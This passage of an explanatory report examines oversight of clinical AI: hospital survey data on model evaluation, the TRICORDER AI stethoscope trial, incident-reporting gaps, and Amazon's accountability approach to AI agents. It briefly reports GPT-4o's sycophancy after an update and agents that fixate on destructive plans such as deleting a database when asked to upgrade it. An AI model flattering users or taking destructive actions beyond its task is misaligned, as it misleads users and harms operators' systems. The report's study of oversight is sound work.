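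Hospitals tend to do all of these checks or none. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 answers from a slightly broader group of hospitals with predictive models. About 47% did all three checks for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of them to that extent. Hospitals that did only one of the checks were more likely to already use generative AI (61%) than those that did all three (40%).

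The latest published survey data show that hospitals are adopting AI quickly, but not whether testing has kept up. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Use of generative AI integrated with health records rose from about 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 2024 evaluation questions covered only predictive models, so they did not measure whether hospitals tested generative tools. The 2026 survey form from the American Hospital Association (2026) includes questions on local evaluation of both predictive models and generative AI, which should begin to provide this information.

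### Which hospitals test least

Chang and colleagues also split the 2024 results by hospital type. The table shows the share of hospitals of each type that evaluated all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
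| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Membership of a larger system makes far more difference than hospital size. The gap in accuracy testing also widened in one year, as the share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The small fall could be due to chance. The figures are not adjusted for one another, so part of each gap may reflect other differences between the hospitals.

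Money probably explains some of this. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to test their models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons that Nong's team suggested for skipping evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical capacity or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it.

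Small hospitals also have too few events to check a model's calibration quickly, and more money wouldn't change that. A hospital with two expected events a month would need four years to collect enough for a reasonably precise check, and its supplier may well have replaced the model by then. Pooling data with similar hospitals would be faster, but the result might not hold for each of them.

Pooling may also inflate the figures for system members. The survey question covers evaluation on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can answer yes if its parent organisation tested the model at a large hospital in another city. The same threshold can work very differently at two sites, as it did with the Epic sepsis model.

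### What a hospital's answer leaves out

The phrase "most models" counts every model equally. A hospital with ten models could evaluate eight that handle billing and scheduling, leave out the two that predict sepsis and falls, and truthfully report that it had evaluated most of them. The survey also does not define how often models must be monitored, so one check in the month after launch counts, as does a monthly check for five years.

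Hospitals use the words differently too. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow ran properly, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time. Of the organisations that had bought AI tools from outside suppliers, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of leaders had a dedicated place to run such tests. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a high rate of "evaluation" can include very light checks.

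The biggest omission for human oversight is any question about the reviewer, since all three survey questions concern the model. A hospital could answer "all models" to each without ever measuring how many wrong outputs its clinicians accept.

Many hospitals already have the kind of committee that the Joint Commission's guidance recommends. In the survey, 66% said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. But 74% named more than one accountable group, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more problems, or each may assume that another is checking, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example.

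About half of the hospitals approached in 2024 responded. The analysts weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and other characteristics, but they couldn't correct for any tendency of better-organised hospitals to reply more often. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports almost identical evaluation rates. Because it uses the same survey, the agreement confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the hospitals answered honestly or knew the correct answers.

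Commercial surveys include more probing questions but are less reliable. *Healthcare Machine Learning Hits Production Scale as Governance Falls Behind* (2026), a press release for Black Book Research's market research, reports answers from 230 healthcare leaders in the United States and the EU. It found that 76% of organisations monitored accuracy after launch, but only 28% monitored the burden on staff and 32% revalidated every major model version. Seven months earlier, the same firm reported in *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026) that 75% did no routine monitoring of drift or performance. The two surveys had different respondents and wording, but the discrepancy between the 76% and 75% figures is large enough to suggest that neither is very reliable.

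### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

A survey counts a hospital as a user of AI even if its staff rarely use the tool. A large British trial measured how much this matters. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to continue as usual. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms, all with regulatory approval, then give yes-or-no answers on weakened heart pumping, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease.

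After 12 months, the practices with the device had not found more heart failure. Their rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times that of the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

Low use is the most likely explanation. The 96 practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations with it, so it reached at most 1.8% of patients. The 972 clinicians who used it did so an average of about 13 times each, or roughly once a month. Kelshiker says in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to the consultation and connected poorly with health records.

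The same article reports that patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure, and three times as many of irregular rhythms, as patients who were not. This is weaker evidence than the main result because, under the TRICORDER protocol, clinicians chose when to use the stethoscope. They would naturally use it on patients who were breathless or had a racing pulse, and such patients are more likely to have heart disease whatever instrument the doctor uses. Randomising practices could not remove this difference between patients.

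Even if the device did double detection, it was used on too few patients to have changed the overall rate much. About 1.9 of every 1,000 patients in these practices were newly diagnosed with heart failure during the trial. At that rate, the 12,725 examined patients would have about 24 diagnoses, and doubling them would add less than 2% to the practices' total of 1,342. The examined patients were probably at higher risk, so the true gain could have been larger, but the trial's data don't show by how much.

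The trial concerns adoption more than error-checking. A practice could have an approved device, trained staff and accurate algorithms and still gain little because nobody had set aside time to use them. Oversight measures such as seeded errors, second readings and drift reports would compete for the same staff time.

### What incident reports record

Manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians report device malfunctions, injuries and deaths to regulators' databases. Hospitals also run internal channels where staff can report errors and near misses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% involved harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% near misses. They also cite a count in which 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled.

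These reports show that AI-enabled devices have been involved in injuries, but they are much less useful for finding the cause. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that the reports rarely distinguish the AI's role from that of hardware, data transfer, workflow or the user, and that the links between reports and software versions are incomplete.

An incident report on an adaptive system can be almost useless if it omits the version number. Suppose a hospital files 12 reports about missed bleeds over a year in which the supplier updated the software in July. If all 12 involved the new version, the hospital would have good reason to suspect the update. But if the reports give only the product's name, and staff wrote some of them weeks after the event, nobody can tell which version each report concerns. The hospital may not know which version was running, particularly if the supplier updates the model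 on its own servers. By contrast, OpenAI could trace GPT-4o's sycophancy to an update within days because it controlled every release and knew the dates.

Failures of human review are even harder to find. If software doesn't mark a bleed and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may record a diagnostic error and the manufacturer a false negative. Or neither may file a report, because a product specified to catch 90% of bleeds can miss one and still meet its specification. An incident form could identify a failure of oversight only if it recorded what the AI displayed, whether the radiologist saw it before she decided, how long she had and how many scans were waiting. In Black Book's January survey, 84% of respondents said their organisations did not consistently record when people overrode AI. The figure is only a rough indication, but it suggests that investigators often lack the facts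 they would need.

### Amazon's argument for accountability

Software companies have the same difficulty tracing a failure to its cause. Press reports in 2026 linked outages at Amazon to AI-assisted code. An investigator testing such a link needs to know which change caused the outage, whether an AI tool wrote it, who approved it and what that person checked.

In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security division, describes how the company tracks who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. That employee stays responsible for the result. Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end", and Amazon combines it with automated safeguards and narrow permissions for each agent.

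He proposes it as an alternative to having people approve each action. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, he told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to emergency-room staff who gradually stop responding to false alarms. Safety specialists call this normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual practice.

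Brandwine's description fits the results of Anthropic's planted-command experiment. He also describes agents that fixate on a destructive plan, such as deleting and rebuilding a database when asked to upgrade it. He says that explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked better than simply forbidding it. Both observations are a practitioner's reports, and he gives no measurements for either.

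As Hembree points out, Amazon has a commercial reason to hold this view, because customers can run many more agents if no person has to approve each step. The Next Web reports in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree. They also sell AI tools, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Accountability settles who must answer for an outage and may make people more careful about what they delegate, but it doesn't give them more time to review the work. An engineer whose review load has doubled, as at the company He and colleagues studied, could end up answering for code that nobody could reasonably have expected her to read. This is the scapegoating that Gaube and colleagues warn about. The logs would still be valuable, especially if they also recorded how long each approval took and what the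 approver had opened.

### Why reports cannot give a failure rate

A single well-documented report can prove that a kind of failure happens. The number of reports can't show how often, because it depends on four things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported

Suppose two hospitals each use an AI tool 100,000 times. At the first, the tool fails once in 1,000 uses, and staff notice and report 40% of the failures. At the second, the tool fails five times in 1,000 uses, but staff notice and report only 2% of the failures.

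| | Failures | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 100 | 40 |
| Second hospital | 500 | 10 |

A regulator who compared the reports would investigate the safer hospital. To correct the mistake, the regulator would need to know both the number of uses and the share of failures each hospital reports. The recall figure has a similar weakness. Its denominator is 903 devices, not the number of times they were used, and a manufacturer can only recall a device for a fault somebody has found.

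Poor oversight makes this worse, because the reviewers are often the people who should notice a failure. If they begin to approve everything, more errors get through but fewer people can report them. A hospital's incident reports could fall in the same months that its reviewers stopped paying attention.

Estimating a rate requires checking a defined set of cases, whether or not anything seemed to go wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study that did this in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where clinicians used a language model for advice. Reviewers checked 1,469 patient visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those visits, the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes, so clinicians kept out only about 42%. The model also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits.

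That 42% is close to a hit rate, which incident reports can't provide, although a recommendation in the notes doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the tool. Both results required someone to look at ordinary visits as well as those that led to a complaint. A hospital could do the same with a random sample of a few hundred cases a year, if it can spare the clinicians to read them.
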